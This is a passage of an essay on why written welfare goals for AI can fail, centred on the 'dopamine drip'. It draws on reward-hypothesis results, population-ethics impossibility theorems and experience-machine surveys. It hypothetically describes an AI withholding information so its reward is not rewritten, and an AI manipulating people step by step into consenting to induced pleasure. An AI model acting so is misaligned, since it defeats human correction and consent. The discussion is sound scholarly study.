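Designers could add a rule against breaking vases, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that anyone could write all such norms into a machine. Perhaps nobody cares about the vase if the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, but those same people may care very much if the vase is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield instead want an AI that can predict whether a community would condemn an action and that counts that condemnation against taking it.

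By this standard, a nurse whose employer said only "make the patients happy" would know that the job did not include drugging them against their will. Today's language models can often predict this too. It is harder to make sure that the prediction affects what an AI does. Human workers usually care about punishment or shame, and they cannot overpower the courts. A machine that could overpower them would need its own goal to count condemnation as bad.

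The economics of contracts suggests that schools may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to pay them by test results, because teachers paid by results have less reason to spend time on creative problem-solving, which tests measure poorly. Similarly, designers who can measure people's pleasure but not their autonomy might do better to reward an AI only weakly for increasing pleasure. The AI's goal would still be incomplete, but the AI would have less incentive to sacrifice whatever the goal omits.

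### Tasks that a reward cannot express

Much work in reinforcement learning assumes the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of some numerical reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined this hypothesis for the standard type of reward. A Markov reward, as this type is called, depends on the current situation, the action taken and perhaps the situation that follows, but not on anything earlier.

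Suppose that an AI chooses one film for Saturday and one for Sunday. The viewer wants a comedy and a documentary, in either order. Let the rewards for a comedy be c₁ on Saturday and c₂ on Sunday, and the rewards for a documentary be d₁ and d₂. For both mixed weekends to be best, they must have the same score, V:

c₁ + d₂ = d₁ + c₂ = V.

The four rewards therefore add up to 2V. A weekend of two comedies scores c₁ + c₂ and a weekend of two documentaries scores d₁ + d₂, so these two scores also add up to 2V. At least one of them must be V or more, so no choice of rewards makes only the mixed weekends best.

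This has the same structure as one of Abel and colleagues' examples, in which an agent must choose each of two actions in exactly one of two situations. In another, a robot on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one. They defined a task in three ways, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of events. For each definition, they proved that some tasks in some environments have no matching Markov reward. They also generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four situations and three actions, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some of the tasks had no matching reward. They also found that a task might have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

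This is a limit on one way of writing goals. "One comedy and one documentary, in either order" states the viewer's goal, but Sunday's reward doesn't take Saturday's film into account. If the description of Sunday's situation includes what the viewer saw on Saturday, the AI can be rewarded for choosing the other kind of film.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under its assumptions, a Markov reward can express someone's preferences about whole histories if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. The preferences in the film example violate the fifth, which concerns how preferences change when the same event comes first in two histories. Adding information to the description of the situation can fix such cases. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives similar conditions for three kinds of task, including some with several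 objectives and some that depend on attitudes to risk.

Welfare often depends on history too. For example, whether handing someone ten pounds keeps a promise depends on what was said last week. A designer who wants an AI to value promises must therefore make sure that its reward can depend on past promises. The drip example does not require this, because a reward in the standard form can penalise keeping an unwilling person on a drip by referring only to the present situation.

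Another axiom, completeness, is harder to apply to welfare. It requires that, for any two outcomes, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Being indifferent between an apple and a banana is different from having no view about how to compare justice with mercy. If some parts of welfare are like justice and mercy, measuring welfare with a single number imposes a comparison that people do not make.

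### When reasonable principles form a circle

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that high-stakes AI systems should not have a complete ranking of outcomes. He relies on population ethics, which asks how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people. Simple formulas give disturbing answers. If only total welfare matters, a future with 10,000 people at welfare 1 is better than one with 100 people at welfare 90, because the totals are 10,000 and 9,000. Philosophers call this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

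If only average welfare matters, the smaller group is better. But suppose the 100 people with welfare of 90 could be joined by either 100 more people at 50 or one person in agony at −500. Adding the 100 people lowers the average to 70, while adding the person in agony lowers it only to about 84, so by this measure it is better to create the person in agony.

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy all of a short list of attractive principles, even if a different formula might avoid both results. Four populations illustrate one of his proofs.

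| Population | People and their welfare |
|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 90 |
| B | 100 people at 91 and 10,000 people at 1 |
| C | 10,100 people at 3 |
| D | 10,100 people at 4 |

B is at least as good as A, because the original people are better off and the extra people have lives worth living. C is at least as good as B, because it has more total welfare, shared equally. D is better than C, because everyone in it is better off. And A is at least as good as D if some group of excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living. Together these judgements imply that A is better than itself.

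Learning the goal from people would not remove the conflict between the principles because, as Eckersley points out, the same conflict would appear in people's choices between pairs of populations. He considers trading the principles off against each other, but each trade-off he considers still violates one of them. He also considers giving one up, but people disagree so much about which to abandon that he thinks it would be irresponsible to choose now.

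He would rather make the AI's objective uncertain. One method is to let the AI treat some pairs of outcomes as undecided. He proves that at least two comparisons in the circle must then be undecided, because any three settled comparisons would determine the fourth. Another method is to assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every such ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the chances of breaking them add up to at least 100%, and at least one principle has a 25% or greater chance of being broken. With n steps in the circle, that minimum is 1/n.

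An AI that can't determine which of two options is better still has to choose what to do. Eckersley suggests that it might do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random or search for a clearly better option, and admits that none of these is ideal. He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful systems with uncertain goals would be less likely to disempower people.

The theorem rules out a complete ranking that respects all four principles. A written goal could still drop one of them, and philosophers have defended doing so. The theorem matters most for a machine that could create vast new populations, such as the Golem Genie with its tiny minds, and has little bearing on the drip, which affects people who already exist. The theorem also takes each person's level of welfare as given, so it cannot determine whether somebody on the drip should count as 90 or as 1.

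### The specification trap

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, combines three older philosophical problems into an argument against fixing an AI's values in advance.

The first is David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", the idea that facts alone do not establish what anyone should do. Someone who prefers one chatbot answer to another might be acting on a moral conviction, a whim, a wish to conform or a misunderstanding. Spizzirri argues that no amount of data about people's choices can settle which ones are good.

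He takes the next problem from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values, such as liberty and equality, have no common measure. A utility function requires one because it gives every outcome a single number. On Berlin's view, people don't know the right weights for these values because none exist.

The last is an extension of the frame problem. An AI may change the world so much that the words in its goal no longer mean what they used to. Suppose that designers tell an assistant to act only with its users' consent, meaning their explicit approval. The assistant becomes part of their lives and wins their trust, and they start approving things they would otherwise have refused. They have consented in the original sense, but the assistant may have manipulated them. The designers had not previously needed to distinguish explicit approval from approval free of manipulation.

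Researchers can partly address these problems by collecting richer data, giving an AI several objectives, or continuing to teach it as the world changes. Spizzirri argues that these remedies undermine one another if the specification is fixed. Richer data will help only if it reflects stable values. If people's values conflict and have no common measure, the data will record that conflict. Several objectives will help only if they keep their meanings while the AI changes the world. New data may also use old categories. For example, a survey question about whether users gave consent won't distinguish free approval from manipulated approval.

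This shows that each remedy is incomplete, but an AI with several objectives and recent data might still do better than one with either alone. Spizzirri accepts that someone may find a fixed method that avoids all three problems, and calls his prediction "an empirical wager, not a logical certainty". His prediction would be wrong if a system with fixed goals and concepts stayed aligned as it became more capable and autonomous and met new situations.

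He also limits the trap to autonomous systems whose specification has stopped changing in response to what it governs. He thinks fixed specifications are often good enough for limited tools that people monitor. Frequent retraining is not enough, in his view, because the AI still pursues a fixed target between updates. He wants systems whose values, and the concepts they use to understand those values, keep developing through their dealings with people. He admits that such values might drift or be manipulated, and that the strongest objection to his paper is that this "open specification" is only a placeholder for a solution.

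### Goals with deliberate gaps

Some researchers respond to Berlin's point by using an incomplete ordering. The AI counts one outcome as better than another only if it is at least as good in every listed respect and better in at least one. Otherwise it leaves the pair unranked. Here are three options for one person, with made-up scores out of ten:

| Option | Pleasure | Autonomy | Friendship |
|---|---|---|---|
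| Life as it is | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Life with better medicine | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| The drip | 10 | 0 | 0 |

We can rank better medicine above life as it is without weighing pleasure against friendship. But the drip scores highest on pleasure and lowest on the rest, so the ordering doesn't rank it against either of the others. An AI that chose at random among the options that nothing else beat would sometimes choose the drip.

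Spizzirri makes a similar complaint about all methods of this kind. The system has to do one thing in the end, so he says it must weigh the values after all, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time. But designers could instead tell the AI to leave people's lives as they are unless the incomplete ordering ranks a change as better. It would then provide the medicine but not the drip, without comparing pleasure with autonomy.

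That rule would also prevent the AI from offering a treatment that slightly reduced someone's autonomy but greatly improved their health, unless that person could authorise an exception. The rule excludes the drip only if the list includes something the drip damages. If the list contained only pleasure, the AI would still choose the drip. Even so, a fixed written goal can exclude the drip while leaving much of what welfare means undecided.

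Spizzirri also rejects adding rules for resolving conflicts between values, because people disagree about those rules too. This is a good objection to the claim that such rules would finally capture human values, but a weaker one to a cautious rule that many people could accept for different reasons.

### Plus, quus and happiness

Philosophers have a more general reason to doubt that any written rule determines how it should be applied. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein describes the paradox that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because people can interpret the rule to fit whatever they do (quoted in *Machines of Meaning*, 2024). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls Saul Kripke's 1982 book the most widely discussed commentary on the subject.

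*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) applies Kripke's example to language models. Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 plus 57, they answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant "quus", where

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

On that reading, the answer should be 5. Every sum the person has done fits both rules, so their past use of "plus" cannot show which they meant. They could explain that adding means counting the two groups together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way.

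The same argument applies to "happy". Until now, people have mostly used the word for those living fairly ordinary lives. An odd rule could fit every past use and yet, once dopamine drips become available, make "happiest" apply to the people on the highest dose. Yudkowsky's example of the smiling faces raises a similar problem about what a machine can learn from examples. Kripke's sceptic goes further and doubts that even the speaker's own mind contains a fact that fixes the meaning.

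In Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein finds the answer in public practice. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) describes how people learn rules, apply them and correct one another, which makes seeming right different from being right. *Philosophical Investigations into AI Alignment* extends such ideas to training data and hard-coded guardrails for AI. The implied terms of a contract are a practical example, because a court can decide what the words require in a case nobody foresaw.

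The paradox is too general to show that welfare is especially hard to specify. It applies equally to addition, and people still write programs that add correctly. If it ruled out written goals, it would rule out "maximise paperclips" as well. It does show that however long a definition is, somebody or something must still interpret it in new cases. Most people would agree on how to do that in the case of the drip, but shared practice helps less when competent speakers disagree about whether a life is happy.

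### From a gap to a drip

These arguments give good reasons to expect that a written welfare goal will be imperfect somewhere. But the imperfection would lead to the drip only if it involved something the drip destroys and the machine optimised hard enough to exploit it. Suppose that designers include pleasure, health, autonomy and friendship, but forget that people get tired of repetition. A thorough optimiser that took this goal literally might give everybody the same excellent day for the rest of their lives, without putting anyone on a drip.

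Designers can also forbid an outcome without first defining welfare. The short rule "Never give anyone a drug they have refused" excludes the drip as Marcus described it. But as with Bostrom's reworded goals, a machine that still values only pleasure may take the next-best option. It might persuade people to accept the drug, as in Spizzirri's example of consent.

Revising the goal over time is more promising, since people don't have to foresee every failure. Contracts often work this way, and assistance games build a form of revision into the AI's objective. Revision works best when harm develops slowly and is as easy to notice as GPT-4o's flattery.

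A drip would be harder to correct because it changes the people who would have to object. Someone on it might say they are very happy and ask to keep the goal as it is. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also warn that a powerful AI that expects people to rewrite its reward may withhold information to prevent this. A rule like Loosemore's, which requires approval before the AI acts, would therefore need that approval to come from people who know what the AI is planning and are not already on the drip.

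## Could the literal reading be right about welfare?

Someone on the drip who asks to stay on it may be asking under the drug's influence, but they may also be right that their life is going well. On the welfare-disagreement view, whether the drip is a disaster depends partly on what welfare is, which people debated long before AI. Some of the horror at the drip may therefore come from a disputed theory of welfare rather than a flaw in the AI.

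### Three theories of welfare

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* defines hedonism about welfare as the view that only pleasures and pains determine how good or bad a life is for the person living it. Desire-satisfaction theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theories hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

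Suppose an AI keeps a woman in intense, unbroken pleasure for the rest of her life. A hedonist should say that her life is going extremely well, unless some other life would have given her even more pleasure. A desire theorist would say that it depends on what she wants. If she wanted to raise her children and finish a book, her life is going badly, however it feels, but if she wanted only pleasure, it is going well. An objective-list theorist would say that her life is going badly even if she asked for it, because she has pleasure but lacks most other good things.

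### Nozick's experience machine

Few philosophers today defend hedonism, partly because of a thought experiment by Nozick (1974). In *The Experience Machine*, he imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you are actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. You choose two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then come out briefly to choose the next two. In the tank, you think it is all really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay outside.

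Nozick expected people to refuse, and gave three reasons. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can build. He then imagined further machines to supply whatever the first one lacked. One turns you into whoever you want to be, and another produces any result in the world that you would have produced. He was most disturbed that these machines live people's lives for them.

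In Nozick's 1989 version of the experience machine, the choice is for life. He also describes someone whose happiness rests on deceptions they never discover: the critics who praise their work laugh at it in private, their partner is unfaithful and their children detest them. Few parents would want that for a child. Nozick insists that contact with reality matters whether or not anyone desires it, and that people desire it because it matters. This puts him closer to the objective-list theorists than to the desire theorists.

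The experience machine provides the experience of love, work and discovery, while the drip provides only pleasure. Anyone who refuses the machine because it isn't real has the same reason to refuse the drip, but someone who would accept the machine might still want more than the pleasure the drip provides.

A majority's refusal doesn't prove that reality is good for people, since most people could be wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation, in which reality's being valuable best explains why so many people care about it for its own sake. The argument is weaker if something else explains the refusals.

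### Reversing the choice

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested another explanation in 2010. He asked undergraduates to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives in an experience machine and being offered the chance to leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported the results of three versions.

| What students learned about their real life | Chose to leave the machine |
|---|---|
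| Nothing | 54% |
| They were in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| They were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

If people cared mainly about reality, most should have left in every version. De Brigard concluded that people prefer the life they are used to, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call this kind of preference status quo bias when it is irrational. De Brigard repeats the argument in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), which also discusses people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

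Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, notes that only 24 students in the study answered each version, so a single answer could move a result by four percentage points. He also describes a reply by Basil Smith, who argued that the students had good reasons to stay in the machine. Leaving would have meant losing every relationship they remembered, and it isn't irrational to hold on to those.

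In an earlier study, *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it. When he gave 79 students Nozick's original case, 84% chose reality. His revised case concerned a stranger, Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all of his best experiences there. Neither option was the status quo for Boris, and students had less reason to think about their own families. About 55% said that Boris should choose the machine.

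Rowland (2017) objected in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that Boris would also have much more fun in the machine. Someone could value reality and still recommend the machine. For example, if contact with reality is worth 2 units of pleasure, a machine life with 9 units is better than a real life with 5, which totals 7. Rowland therefore told 81 people recruited online that Boris would be equally happy either way. Seventy-three, about 90%, said he should choose the real life.

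The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, as a hedonist would. But he did ask them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. People with no preference should also have split about evenly between the two boxes.

A better objection is that choosing reality in Rowland's case involves giving up no pleasure, so even someone who is 95% sure that hedonism is true has a 5% chance of gaining something by choosing the real life. Rowland's result shows that most people give reality some weight, but not how much pleasure they would sacrifice for it.

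Weijers's later surveys suggest that much of the appeal of reality is other people. Of 140 Americans offered a far more enjoyable life in a machine, 42% said accepting would be best for them. In another version, respondents' family and friends had already entered separate machines, and respondents would meet no real people in their own. Of the 101 people given this version, 68% said they should accept.

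In the survey closest to the drip case, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven asked people about a pill that changes how they feel without changing what they perceive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 53% favoured the pill, compared with 29% who favoured the machine. However, someone who takes the pill can presumably still see friends and go to work, while the drip in most tellings ends ordinary life.

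*The experience machine and the expertise defense*, by Guido Löhr, reports evidence that philosophers' judgements about the thought experiment are no more reliable than other people's. Of the philosophers who chose reality, 46% had ignored or embellished the terms of the thought experiment, compared with 39% of other people.

These experiments undermine the claim that nearly everybody rejects hedonism as soon as they think about the machine, though they don't show that hedonism is true, since a survey can't settle what is good for anyone. An AI's designers could reasonably expect most people to refuse a life of induced pleasure, but should also expect a sizeable minority to want something like it.

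### The case for pleasure

Hedonists also have arguments of their own. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) argues that nothing can benefit or harm someone unless it affects what their experiences are like. If fame or success could benefit people without affecting their experiences, he reasons, it could also benefit them after they died. But Vincent van Gogh's enormous posthumous fame, he says, did not make his life any less unfortunate, which is part of its tragedy.

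Many philosophers reject this, and Bramble acknowledges that the example is not decisive, because fame after death might benefit people slightly. Another objection to his view is that it implies a partner's affairs do not harm the person in Nozick's story at all, provided the deception never affects how anything feels.

*In Defense of Happiness*, by Matthew Silverstein, tries to explain why people refuse the machine even if pleasure is all that is good for them. He argues that the desire for pleasure shapes all their other desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this claim hard to establish, because people who refuse the machine appear to be choosing less pleasure, and Silverstein has to explain their choice by a motive they are unaware of.

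Even a convinced hedonist need not want the drip. In *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, David Pearce, who wants biotechnology to abolish suffering, complains that people misjudge his goal by picturing soma, the drug that keeps the citizens in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* docile, or a laboratory rat that presses a lever to stimulate its own brain until it dies of neglect. Pearce calls drugs and electrodes "dirty and inelegant stopgaps". He would rather change people's genes so that they live with "gradients" of well-being, feeling better or worse as events warrant but never miserable. He thinks such people could be more curious, more loving and more varied in their interests than people are now.

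Bramble also puts great weight on diverse pleasures. If diversity matters, decades of a single sensation could be a poor life by hedonist standards. An AI told to maximise pleasure would then have to provide many kinds of it, and might build something more like Nozick's machine than the drip.

But Pearce's future depends on his assumption that people will choose pleasant lives that also contain love and discovery. A maximiser need not share that assumption. If a duller state contained slightly more pleasure, an AI that maximised only total pleasure would choose it, and so would a strict hedonist. Someone who still preferred Pearce's version would value something besides the amount of pleasure.

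### What the electrodes produced

The idea that a machine could produce pleasure directly owes much to experiments that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. They implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the animals control the current with a lever. According to Pearce's account of this research, a rat may press the lever up to 10,000 times an hour, all day and night, if the electrode is in the right place. It will also cross a strongly electrified grid to reach the lever. But stimulating most of the brain has little effect on motivation, and in some regions animals work hard to avoid the current.

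Doctors, including the psychiatrist Robert Heath, later implanted electrodes in people. Pearce says that only depressed or deeply unhappy people stimulate themselves compulsively. The woman with the thalamic electrode, whom Turner discusses, may have been one of them, since she had chronic pain. But Pearce is an advocate summarising other people's research, and a few seriously ill patients are a poor guide to how healthy people would react.

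Pearce also claims that such stimulation never becomes boring. The rats' behaviour can't establish this, because pressing a lever shows that an animal wants the current, not that it enjoys it.

Neuroscientists, notably Kent Berridge and his colleagues, have found that wanting and liking depend on different but overlapping brain systems. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* summarises the evidence. Researchers measure liking by watching animals' faces. Rats lick their lips at tastes they like and gape at those they dislike, and these reactions change with their needs much as human pleasure does. Very salty water normally makes rats gape, but rats short of salt lick their lips. Researchers can measure wanting by seeing how hard an animal will work for a reward.

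Dopamine turns out to affect mainly wanting:

- Mice with raised dopamine levels work harder for sweet food, but show no more sign of liking it when they get it.
- People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost many of their dopamine neurons, enjoy chocolate milk as much as anyone else.
- Drugs that block dopamine make people want amphetamine and cocaine less, but don't reduce the pleasure of taking them.
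- When a drug raises people's dopamine, the increase matches how much more of the drug they say they want, not how much they say they like it.

A literal dopamine drip might therefore leave people with intense cravings and little pleasure, and so fail by hedonist standards too. Pearce accepts that dopamine is not a pleasure chemical, and describes a theory that the brain's natural opioids are more directly responsible for pleasure. He adds that rats and monkeys with unlimited heroin still eat and sleep, whereas those with unlimited cocaine, which raises dopamine, do little but take it and die within a month.

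An AI's response to this discovery depends on its stated goal. If the goal is pleasure, the AI can learn the same neuroscience and replace dopamine with whatever produces liking, so the original worry remains. If the engineers defined happiness as a high level of dopamine, the AI would keep the drip running even though nobody was enjoying it. Hedonists and their critics could agree that this was a failure, because dopamine would be a bad proxy for pleasure.

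*Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* also concludes that because people want more than pleasure, an AI should not simply maximise it. The evidence supports the claim about what people want, but one commenter asked who defends hedonism by claiming that people want only pleasure. Bramble does not, and he could accept the results of all these experiments and reply that people often want things that do them no good.

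### Three complaints about the drip

People who object to the drip may think that the state it produces is not good for the people in it, that the AI had no right to impose it, or that it is not what the engineers meant. In other cases, some of these complaints apply without the others.

| Case | Is it good for the person? | Did they consent? | Is it what the instruction meant? |
|---|---|---|---|
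| An AI forces the drip on everyone after engineers ask for happiness | Disputed | No | No |
| An adult who understands the consequences asks for permanent pleasure and gets it | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| A hedonist engineer asks for the most pleasure possible, by any means, and the AI forces a drip on the public | Disputed | No | Yes |

A hedonist can reject the complaint in the first column and accept the other two. Hedonism about welfare is a theory of what is good for people, and it doesn't settle what anyone may do to them. A surgeon can be certain that an operation would benefit a patient and still have no right to perform it after the patient refuses. A hedonist could likewise say that people on the drip are better off, that the AI wronged them by putting them on it, and that the engineers were plainly hoping for better medicine and longer holidays.

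Hedonistic utilitarians are in a harder position because they also think the right action is whatever produces the most pleasure overall. For them, a refusal matters only because of its effects, such as the distress of people who are injected by force. Nozick asked what a few moments of distress were compared to a lifetime of bliss. He was addressing people deciding for themselves, but an AI with a utilitarian goal could make the same comparison for people who had refused.

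Consent also protects people who want the pleasure. One commenter on *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* said they would accept a machine that simulated a whole reality with them in charge. Another disliked the idea of being cut off from everyone, but would probably accept if the only alternative were their present life. They would also be bothered if other people didn't get the same choice. Pearce asks what right anyone will have to make others suffer once suffering is optional. An AI that banned induced pleasure for everyone would also be imposing a theory of welfare, though the people it refused could at least change its rule later.

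### When the AI changes what people want

Consent is a weaker safeguard if an AI can change what people want. In a discussion with Loosemore, a reader suggested that a clever AI could use nonviolent "choice engineering" to make people want a state like the one the drip produces. Loosemore answered that if Buddhist monks asked an AI to help them into such a state, that would be their decision, and his essay was not about them.

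He dismissed the idea that an AI could win over everybody else as speculation. He also argued that an AI with his checking code would first have to ask people whether it could change their preferences in this way, and they would refuse. The reader doubted that people would understand the question. People agree to tasty food, then to slightly tastier food, and the AI might lead them through a long series of small improvements to direct reward stimulation, with their consent at every step.

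Loosemore is right that nobody had shown an AI could do this to a whole population, and that it would be cheating to give the AI whatever power the story needs. But the reader's example needs only a series of offers, each a little more attractive than the last. Loosemore's rule would stop the process if the AI had to disclose where the offers were leading, but the AI might never break the rule if it needed approval only for the next step.

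Desire-satisfaction theories have particular trouble here. Before the AI starts, a man wants to see his friends and finish his garden. Afterwards he wants only to lie still and feel good, and he does. If only his new desires count, the AI has improved his life by replacing desires that were hard to satisfy with an easy one. A desire theorist could count only his original desires, but people's desires change throughout their lives, and few people think an adult is badly off because he never became the astronaut he wanted to be as a child. The theorist could instead count only desires for things worth wanting. That would exclude the man's new desire, but it would also add a standard other than desire, much as an objective-list theory does.

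A hedonist has no such trouble judging the man's welfare, because on that view only his pleasure matters. But a hedonist can still say that the AI manipulated him. If it did, his agreement is poor evidence that he consented, just as praise from someone on the drip is poor evidence that the drip is good.

De Brigard's experiment suggests that an AI might not need to manipulate anybody to get their approval. In Weijers's study, 16% of students would have entered Nozick's machine, while 46% of De Brigard's would have stayed in one when told nothing about their real lives. The two groups answered different questions, so the comparison is rough. Still, an AI that connected people first and asked them afterwards could probably get approval from far more people than one that asked beforehand.

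Nozick's original machine had a partial safeguard, letting people out every two years to choose again. Some of Weijers's students counted this against the machine, saying that coming out would be depressing. A ten-minute break might be too short for people on a drip, who would need to be off the drug long enough to care again about what they had given up.
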